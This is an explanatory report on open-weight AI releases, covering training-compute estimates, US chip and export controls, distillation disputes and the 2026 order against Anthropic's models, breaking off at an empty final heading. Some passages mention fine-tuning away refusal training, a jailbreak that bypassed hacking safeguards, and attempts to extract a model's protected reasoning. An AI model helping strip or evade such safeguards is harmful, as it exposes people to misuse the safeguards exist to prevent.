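# Releasing larger and multimodal open-weight AI models under export controls and safety frameworks

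## What an open-weight release is and how a model's size is counted

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These parameters, commonly called weights, are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output, and a modern model has billions of them. During training, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The final weights contain most of what training produced. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send in requests and get back answers.

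According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, major open-weight releases since January 2025 have narrowed the gap to the leading closed models. Its main examples are R1 and the Qwen models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. In the same period, OpenAI released open weights for the first time since 2019.

Four things can prevent or change such a release. The developer needs enough computing power to train the model. American or Chinese export law may require a licence before certain technology goes to foreigners, and a public download page is open to foreigners by default. Safety law may require tests, notices or documents. The developer may also have its own safety framework, a published policy that names the dangerous abilities that would lead it to add safeguards or withhold a model. The following sections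 cover these in order. Several of the rules depend on a model's size, which can be counted in more than one way.

### What a person can do with the weights

Anyone who downloads the model can run it, alter it and pass it on. Running it takes only hardware, either the user's own or a cloud company's. Requests don't go through the developer's servers, so the developer cannot log them, refuse them or close the user's account. This appeals equally to hospitals with confidential records and to fraudsters.

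Altering a model mostly means fine-tuning it, or continuing its training briefly on new data to teach it a task, style or language. Developers use fine-tuning before release to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and other people can use it afterwards to undo that training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes the cost and effort of this as "minimal". It also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through small changes that standard evaluations often failed to flag.

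An open-weight release is permanent because weights are a file that others can copy, and deleting the original does not remove the copies on other sites and private disks. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) lists asking a provider to recall a model from the market among its powers from August 2026. The provider of an open-weight model could take down its own page but could not reach the copies. Licence terms don't help much either. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway, which Özcan and colleagues cite as evidence that such terms are only weakly binding.

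Published weights cannot be recalled, whether the model is harmless or dangerous, so a company has to judge the risks before publication. If it finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can patch or withdraw the model the same day, but if it has already published the weights, it can only release a better version alongside the old one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists pre-release testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities for open-weight models.

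### Open-weight and open-source

People often call these models "open-source", but most don't fully fit the term. Open-source software has public code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. An AI model consists of weights, the code that trained them and the training data. Özcan and colleagues point out that many supposedly open releases leave out the data or much of the code, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the model or check what it learned from. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that Chinese releases usually include the model's structure and weights but not the training data, data-preparation pipelines or training code.

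According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act treats a model as free and open-source if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it without payment, and if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The training data need not be public, but the developer must still provide a summary of it. A model can therefore count as open-source under the Act without meeting the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open-source software, which also requires training code and information about the data. A licence that bars commercial use, or requires a separate agreement above some number of monthly users, disqualifies a model under the Act even if its weights are public. "Open-weight" is the safer term because it means only that the parameters can be downloaded.

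### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about the length of a short word or part of a longer one. A multimodal model can also take in or produce images, audio or video. Software typically cuts these into pieces too, such as small squares of a picture, and converts them into a form the model can process alongside text. Many multimodal models can take in images but not produce them.

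The number of parameters, the obvious measure of a model's size, is misleading for many large models because they are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them to process each token. A dense model, by contrast, uses all of its parameters for every token. *MAI-1*, Lockwood's page of technical notes on Microsoft's models, reports that MAI-Thinking-1 has 512 experts and uses 8 at a time, so 35 billion of its 1 trillion parameters are active for any one token.

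The other measure is the amount of computing that went into training, in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Most of it goes on pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns from general data, and the standard estimate for that phase is short:

**FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 in the formula comes from counting operations. To process a token, the model multiplies by each active parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, derives the formula this way. So does Epoch AI's *Estimation*,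 which explains how that research organisation fills its database of AI models. Both count only active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model.

The size calculations use three invented models as examples. Model A is text-only and moderate in size, Model B is large and multimodal, and Model C is larger still and both multimodal and multilingual.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
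| Total parameters | 120 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Active parameters | 6 billion | 50 billion | 100 billion |
| Active share | 5% | 5% | about 4% |
| Training tokens | 30 trillion | 40 trillion | 60 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

For Model A, the formula gives 6 × 6 billion × 30 trillion, or 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP. The other models' figures are calculated the same way. It is easy to use total parameters by mistake, which would give Model A about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times too high and more than the correct figure for Model B. The European Commission's guidelines make this mistake slightly easier because they define the parameter term as the total number, but they offer the formula only for dense models.

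The invented models are similar to real ones. ChinaTalk lists a Qwen model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which the name indicates 95 billion are active. That is close to Model C's size. Model C's training compute is still somewhat higher than that of the most heavily trained Chinese models of October 2026, which ChinaTalk puts at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, drawing on Epoch AI's estimates.

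The same formula shows why so many people can fine-tune a model. Continuing Model A's training on a billion tokens, a generous amount for teaching one narrow skill, would take 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of the original run. At typical efficiency, that is about 25 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, although Model A's weights are too large to fit on just one.

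### Why the two measures disagree

Model C has 20 times as many parameters as Model A and used about 33 times as much training compute. Compute grew more than parameters because Model C trained on twice as many tokens, although it has only 17 times as many active parameters. For any given token, some 2.3 trillion of Model C's parameters are inactive and add almost no arithmetic, so they barely affect the FLOP total.

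A model with fewer parameters can also take more compute to train. By the formula, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, slightly more than Model C, with a sixth of the parameters. Models with the same total parameter count can also differ widely in training compute. MAI-Thinking-1 and Model B both have 1 trillion parameters, but MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion active and, as Lockwood reports, 30 trillion pretraining tokens. That gives about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, around half of Model B's figure.

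Which number describes the model better depends on the purpose. Total parameters determine what a user needs to run it, because all of them have to be in memory. Epoch AI observes in its work on the cost of running mixture-of-experts models that the total also determines how much the chips must read from memory for each token they generate. Stored at one byte per parameter, which is already a compressed form, Model A takes 120 gigabytes and fits on two H100 chips of 80 gigabytes each. Model C takes 2.4 terabytes and would fill thirty. Almost anyone can therefore run Model A, but running Model C takes a powerful server or the money to rent one.

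The case is less clear for judging ability. ChinaTalk argues that FLOP makes mixture-of-experts models look weaker than they are, and that total parameters are a much better guide to the Chinese frontier, where developers favour the design because they are short of chips. It concedes that developers choose the total and can settle just under a threshold. They may be able to trim idle parameters without noticing a difference in the result, whereas lowering FLOP means training less, which will probably have a noticeable effect. The EU sets its threshold in FLOP and a Chinese draft uses both measures, so the same model can be large under one law and small under another.

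### What the estimate leaves out

Some omissions are minor. The formula leaves out part of the computation in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in a passage. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide to the arithmetic of language models, accepts this omission for the sake of a simple rule of thumb. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the short formula differed by about 6 per cent from a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. They expect the gap to matter only if developers start training mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

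Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap in the pretraining formula. In this later phase of training, the model produces many attempts at a problem, an automatic check or another model scores them, and the model is adjusted to strengthen whatever led to the good ones. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, which the pretraining formula doesn't count, on top of the six for training on it. If Model B's developer trained on 5 trillion tokens of such attempts, that would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the pretraining figure. Generation can take a much larger share of the computing. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained by having it play itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. How much computing language models now use in this phase is mostly private, though Erben and colleagues note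 that it made up a significant part of the total at DeepSeek.

A later training phase can change a model while barely adding to its FLOP total. Erben and colleagues describe a round of preference training in which the Allen Institute for AI taught a 405-billion-parameter model to favour better answers over worse ones. It took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, some five orders of magnitude less than the original training, and raised an average performance score from 58.2 to 61.2.

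The European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, not just pretraining. On a plain reading, this includes reinforcement learning. Providers must also count the computing used to generate synthetic data (text or images that another model generated) if the data are not public. Discarded samples count too, so a provider that generates 100 and keeps 10 counts all 100. Providers need not count evaluations, failed experiments, the training of reward models (which score a model's attempts) or, in distillation, the training of the stronger parent model whose outputs the new model learns from.

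That last exclusion makes a great difference to small models. Suppose Model A's developer had used Model C to write 3 trillion private tokens for it. Generating them would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and bring Model A's total to 1.7 × 10^24. If the Commission also counted Model C's own training, Model A's total would be nearly 3.8 × 10^25, higher than Model C's, even though Model A is a twentieth of the size.

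The Commission disagreed with its outside experts on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude it for reusable data because such data resemble human writing in their effect, an auditor could hardly identify them in a dataset, and a company that makes its own should not fare worse than one that buys them. These are good practical arguments, but the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Although the Commission's guidelines are not binding, the Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will base enforcement on them, so a developer with European users has good reason to follow them. One odd side effect is that a company that publishes its synthetic data may leave the compute used to make them out of its total.

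Both approaches exclude failed training runs, which Erben and colleagues see as adding more to general knowledge than to any one model. A finished model's FLOP count is therefore lower than the total compute its developer needed, sometimes by a wide margin.

Training compute is harder to count for multimodal models. If a developer trains an image component separately and then joins it to a language model, Erben and colleagues add the compute used to train each. If the developer freezes the language model while the new part learns, each frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, because training doesn't compute a correction for it. Image generators often reuse the same parameters many times for one picture, and the short formula fails in those cases. The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed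 they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on H100 chips at half of peak speed come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This method also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning without a separate estimate, provided that the developer kept good logs.

Even a careful count of training compute is approximate. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so a reported 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could mean anything from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU's 10^25 threshold. Outside estimates are much less certain. Epoch AI's highest confidence grade for its own figures allows for an error of a factor of three either way. With an error that large, an outside estimate for Model B could be as high as the true figure for Model C.

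## Getting the computing power: how chip controls delay large open models

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the fastest AI chips, and since 2022 the US has required licences to ship them to China. For several years, Chinese developers could still rent these chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers over the internet. Limits on these rentals particularly affect open-weight releases because Chinese companies publish many of the largest open models.

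### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set this limit. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, and BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027. It also repealed a 2025 rule that included a control on model weights.

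The new rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a restricted company. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, a company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 24 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but not systems that generate text, images, audio or video.

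Whoever supplies or holds the chips must get the licence, while the developer finds less computing power to rent. The rule can also cover chips that reached a data centre years ago. An owner who starts using installed chips to serve a restricted company above the limit needs permission for the change, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

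Splitting a cluster between buildings does not avoid the 12 million limit if the buildings work as one, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a whole. Common ownership alone does not link two sites, according to AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a law firm's Chinese-language analysis. The firm also finds it unsettled whether the limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them together. If it applies to all of them together, two Chinese developers that each rented 400 Nvidia H100s in the same data centre would exceed it, although neither would alone.

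Renting through an intermediary does not help either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS's controls also cover customers elsewhere who train models for a restricted company, take part in such training or provide models to one. Taken literally, "providing" models could describe a European developer that publishes weights, since Chinese companies can download them. BIS probably does not intend this reading, which goes well beyond its stated aim of stopping restricted companies from training advanced models on American chips. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

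An older control also limits what a developer can rent below 12 million TPP. BIS now says its existing rules already required a licence when a restricted company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that view, a Chinese developer without a licence cannot take over a small data centre just below the limit and has to be a minority customer in a larger one.

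BIS's authority to restrict remote access to chips is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and that it had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. Both points could support a legal challenge. In the meantime, an operator that ignores the rule risks losing its supply of American chips.

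Separately, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to five more countries where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This requirement applies regardless of the 12 million limit, but it exempts recipients that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, though BIS's summary names only the five. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, according to a Financial Times story that Reuters cites in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

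Data centres that already provided more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. AnJie Broad stresses that applying by then is not enough. VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, reports that BIS gave the same date in guidance on 1 December and will review requests case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies to most direct sales to restricted companies. Still, as of early December, a Chinese developer that rents a large cluster abroad cannot be sure of keeping it past mid-February.

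### How long training takes below the limit

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing 12 million by that gives 758 chips, close to the 750 that Reuters reports. A developer using a newer chip two and a half times as fast would reach the limit with about 300.

The time needed for a training run follows from the size of the cluster:

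**Training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)**

Chips do not sustain their peak speed throughout a long training run, because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and faults interrupt the work. At an assumed 35 per cent of peak, 750 H100s perform 750 × 990 trillion × 0.35, or about 2.6 × 10^17 operations a second, which is 2.2 × 10^22 a day. Model A's pretraining, at 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP, would take 48 days. Model B's would take about a year and a half, and Model C's more than four years.

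| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on 750 H100s at 35% of peak | 48 days | 1.5 years | 4.4 years |
| At 25% of peak | 67 days | 2.0 years | 6.1 years |
| At 50% of peak | 34 days | 1.0 year | 3.1 years |
| H100s needed to finish in 90 days at 35% | about 400 | about 4,500 | about 13,400 |

The assumed chip speed is safer than the assumed share of peak speed achieved. The European Commission's H100 example in the previous section implies almost the same chip speed, but it uses a 50 per cent share of peak, which would shorten every run by almost a third.

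Training time also depends on the length of the numbers used. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same for both because TPP multiplies speed by number length. A developer that trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic could at best halve the training times. If it also reached 50 per cent of peak speed, Model B would take about six months and Model C about a year and a half.

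Other omissions make the estimates too short. They cover only pretraining and leave no time for experiments, failed runs or serving customers on the same cluster. Reinforcement learning on 5 trillion tokens, as assumed for Model B in the previous section, would add about three months at 35 per cent.

All of this applies only to restricted companies. Under this rule, an American or European developer could rent 13,400 H100s and pretrain Model C in three months. A Chinese developer could pretrain Model A in three months without reaching the limit, but would need about six times the limit for Model B and nearly 18 times for Model C. ChinaTalk puts the most heavily trained real Chinese models at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 2.4 years on 750 H100s.

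### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Reuters reported on 26 November that two Chinese developers of large open models were behind schedule or expected to be. Two unnamed people said Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model designed with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One of them said the delay was partly due to American companies' defences against distillation. That person also said that Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

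The rule is unlikely to have caused much of the delay so far. It took effect late in the month when GLM-5.5 was due, and existing data centres can continue until February. Any effect would be on the further slip to 2027. Ordinary engineering trouble also delays big training runs, and outsiders can't tell how much of this delay it caused.

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters. The person said that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall if Moonshot lost overseas access entirely, and that the company expects the time between major releases would then grow from the usual six months to 12 months or longer. The person estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027.

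Moonshot's public release dates help in judging that estimate. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so on the usual schedule K4 would arrive around January 2027. A mid-2027 release would come about 12 months after K3, which matches the forecast for a complete loss of overseas computing. The delay could be shorter if BIS licenses some of Moonshot's suppliers.

VOA repeats these claims and credits them to Reuters, so its article doesn't confirm them independently. Another report partly supports the idea that Moonshot is losing access. According to The Business Times, The Information reported that the company had abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot declined to comment.

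### The dispute over distillation

Reuters' source blamed part of Z.ai's delay on defences against developers who send a stronger model many questions and train their own models on its answers. This kind of distillation is cheaper than having people write the answers or using reinforcement learning. American companies object when others distil their closed models without permission.

According to The Business Times, Anthropic said in September that it had traced almost 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working they do before answering, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers, and neither VOA nor Reuters reports an independent check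 of the accusations.

Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. Moonshot made that statement two months before Anthropic's accusation, so it was not responding to it. An unnamed person quoted by Reuters contradicted the company, saying that the American defences had slowed Moonshot's development and that it had begun distilling from Google and Meta models instead.

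Limiting chips probably delays the largest models more than blocking distillation does. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that anti-distillation measures mainly affect post-training, the later stages that refine a model, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship releases. He expects limits on remote computing to have a major effect on the large pretraining runs that flagships need.

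The quantities fit his view. If each of the 200 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, which is a generous guess, they would total 1 trillion tokens, or 2.5 per cent of Model B's pretraining data, and they were spread over several companies. The exchanges could still be very valuable for post-training, which uses far less data and depends more on its quality. A flagship model needs post-training before release, so the defences may have delayed GLM-5.5 by slowing that step.

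Developers of open-weight models cannot block distillation in this way, because users can run the models privately.

### Ways round the limits

Chinese chips are the most obvious substitute for American ones. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its Ascend processors. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, he said, so the rule should hurt them more. One of Reuters' unnamed sources says Moonshot now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers too.

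Triolo thinks China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training, and he calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, although switching to domestic chips could leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign restrictions later.

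Some Nvidia chips can still reach China legally. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, case by case instead of presuming denial, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) explains. Each sale still needs a licence, and the firm warns that applying for one takes work.

Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe, according to Reuters' source, but this only partly avoids the controls. European data centres avoid the new licence requirement for the five added countries, but the 12 million limit still applies to them. Katten warns that a large dedicated cluster or a customer under Chinese control can trigger the licence requirement in an allied country. A developer could perhaps rent below the limit at several unconnected sites. That would help with experiments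 or several smaller models, but joining the sites to train a single large model would probably make them count as linked data centres.

The remaining option is to make a smaller model perform better. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. The Reuters report mentions no independent test of this claim. A model with fewer total parameters also doesn't necessarily take less computing power to train.

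Reusing an existing model saves compute because the developer doesn't have to repeat the pretraining. On 750 H100s running at 35 per cent of peak, the reinforcement learning imagined for Model B would take about three months, while pretraining the model from scratch would take a year and a half. A Chinese developer that already had Model B could therefore keep improving it without a licensed cluster, but would have to wait for more chips to train a larger successor.

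## Whether US export law lets a developer publish weights

An American developer can currently put a model's weights online without an export licence, whatever the model's size. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, this depends on four questions: whether the regulations cover the weights, whether BIS's control list names them, whether publication takes them out of the regulations, and whether BIS has written to the developer to require a licence anyway. BIS has to issue a rule to change its list, but it can send a letter overnight, as Commerce did in June 2026 to Anthropic, an American developer of closed models.

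### What the regulations cover

The EAR cover software and technology that are in the United States or come from it, along with some foreign products that depend on American technology. If an American company trains a model in the United States, the regulations cover the weights from the start. Sending the weights abroad is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's home country.

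Coverage by US export rules seldom means that a company needs a licence. BIS assigns an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) to each kind of item it singles out. Everything else is classed as EAR99, which companies can send to most countries without a licence. They still need one for embargoed countries such as Cuba, for recipients on BIS's blacklists and for uses such as making chemical weapons. No ECCN currently lists the weights of general-purpose models, so they most likely fall under EAR99. The weights of a model trained specifically on controlled missile designs could be classified differently, because they might contain technology that an ECCN does list.

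### ECCN 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put model weights on its export control list only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. The entry did not cover published weights, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. A company with a model above the threshold therefore needed a licence to send the weights privately to a foreign partner, but not to publish them.

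Closed models were subject to a worldwide licence requirement, with a presumption of refusal outside a short list of allied countries, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a July 2026 guide for companies. A companion provision, § 734.9(l), extended this requirement to weights from foreign data centres built around American chips. BIS also warned American cloud companies to look out for foreign-owned customers who might train such a model in the United States and then take the weights.

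The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had to comply with most of it from 15 May, according to the GAO, the auditor that works for Congress. On 13 May, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts, and the head of BIS told his enforcement staff not to apply it. Neither step removed the rule's text, but accounts often treat the announcement as the rescission. The law firm Akin Gump titled its note on the announcement *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic case, also dates the rescission to May 2025.

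ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. The GAO concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. In July the National Law Review warned that Commerce could start enforcing the control again without notice. That possibility ended on 19 November 2026, when the rule on remote access to chips formally rescinded the old rule. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives both dates correctly. Law firms' summaries of the new rule describe no replacement entry for weights.

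Export conditions on chips can still restrict model weights. When Commerce eased exports of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, it required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them, according to the National Law Review. Depending on how BIS interprets that promise, a Chinese developer that trained a model on such a cloud might be unable to transfer the weights out to publish them.

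### How publication takes weights out of the rules

Under § 734.7 of the EAR, technology or software falls outside the regulations once the public can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it further. The section lists posting on a website open to everyone as an example, so an ordinary download page should qualify. After that, BIS cannot require a licence to download the file, whatever its classification on the control list or the recipient's country, even if the recipient is a Chinese military laboratory.

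Some releases that companies call open may not meet this test. If a developer approves each applicant before allowing a download, or its licence forbids users to share the file, it has restricted dissemination. A ban on military use is less of a problem because it restricts use rather than dissemination. The EAR continue to apply during a private preview for selected partners, because such a preview is not publication.

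BIS could also narrow the § 734.7 exclusion by issuing a new rule, perhaps with immediate effect as in November, because the EAR have no statutory limit to prevent it, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. In sanctions law, which the Treasury runs separately, Congress wrote a similar protection for "informational materials" into the statute. Section 734.7 already protects encryption software less than other software.

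### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to them anywhere in the world without a licence. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the order the first American export control on an AI model itself.

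BIS used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. It had also restricted an Nvidia chip this way in April 2025, and the only public record was Nvidia's financial filing.

Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 of the regulations covers military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to foreign nationals of every country. 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to ask him whether Commerce had followed that statute's interagency and public-notice process, and whether open-weight models already in unrestricted use had the same dangerous ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

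According to Fortune (2026), the concern was that users could bypass the models' guardrails. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention a possible jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its refusals) that affected protections against hacking. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same thing. Loveless, an export lawyer, finds the government's position persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She reasons that officials who feared a leak of cyber capabilities acted cautiously by stopping access first and arguing about the technical merits later. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts.

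Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. Its foreign staff also lost access. The EAR do not count American citizens or permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate the effect when they argue that the order shut out most engineers at American laboratories because up to 70 per cent of technical staff there are foreign-born.

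A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. According to the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back the next day with additional safeguards. The National Law Review reported in July that Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, so in practice access to that model remained restricted after the licence requirement ended.

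On 23 June, while the order was in force, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in the federal court in Washington. It argued that using a model through the cloud is not a release under the export rules, and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little practical reason to decide either point.

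### Why sending weights is more clearly an export

Anthropic's customers sent questions to its servers and got answers back, but never received the models. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is hard to call an export. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release of the technology, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about it. BIS's earlier advice that cloud computing falls outside the EAR also supports this view. Tech Policy Press similarly notes that export law developed around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, while a hosted model is continuously available to anyone who can call it.

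Commerce could reply that customers can use distillation to extract much of a model's ability from its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a different theory, in which a particular answer counts as technology if it contains the information needed to make a controlled item. That might justify controlling dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter named the models rather than particular answers.

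Sending weights avoids most of these difficulties because the recipient gets the model itself. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that an adversary could study the model to build a competitor. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. An American company that sends its weights to a server in Paris has exported a file in the ordinary sense of the word.

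The law is less certain for foreign staff inside the United States. Weights resemble object code because computers run them and people can't read them, and object code is exempt from the deemed-export rule. BIS treated weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091 (the "E" marks the technology group), but that entry no longer exists and a court might classify them differently. Nobody needed to settle the question while weights had no licence requirement.

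Oddly, export law therefore gives a developer a stronger defence than Anthropic had if it releases its weights to everyone, and a weaker one if it sends them only to a few chosen foreigners.

### Whether a letter could stop a release

BIS would have to send its letter before the weights were public. The EAR cover unpublished weights, and a letter like Anthropic's would stop the developer from sending them to foreign testers, hosting companies and probably some of its own staff.

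It is less clear that the letter could stop the developer from posting the weights online. The government could argue that uploading a file to a site that foreigners can reach sends it abroad while the EAR still cover it. The developer could reply that § 734.7 lists this kind of posting as a way of publishing, so the EAR stop covering the file once it is uploaded. The developer's reading fits the text better, but testing it would mean risking criminal penalties, and Anthropic, which also had good arguments, complied within hours.

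Section 744.22 would also fit a public release a little better than it fit Anthropic's service. Anthropic could have blocked suspicious customers, whereas a developer that publishes weights knows that military-intelligence agencies can download them. Commerce would still have to explain why that risk justified requiring a licence for every foreigner. It couldn't rely on the November rule's power to send letters, because that power concerns chips bound for data centres.

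BIS can't require a license for weights that are already published, so it needs to know about a release in advance. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day cyber review before release. A developer that took part would give officials a month to send a letter requiring a license, which may discourage the companies whose models most need testing from taking part.

### Whether weights are speech

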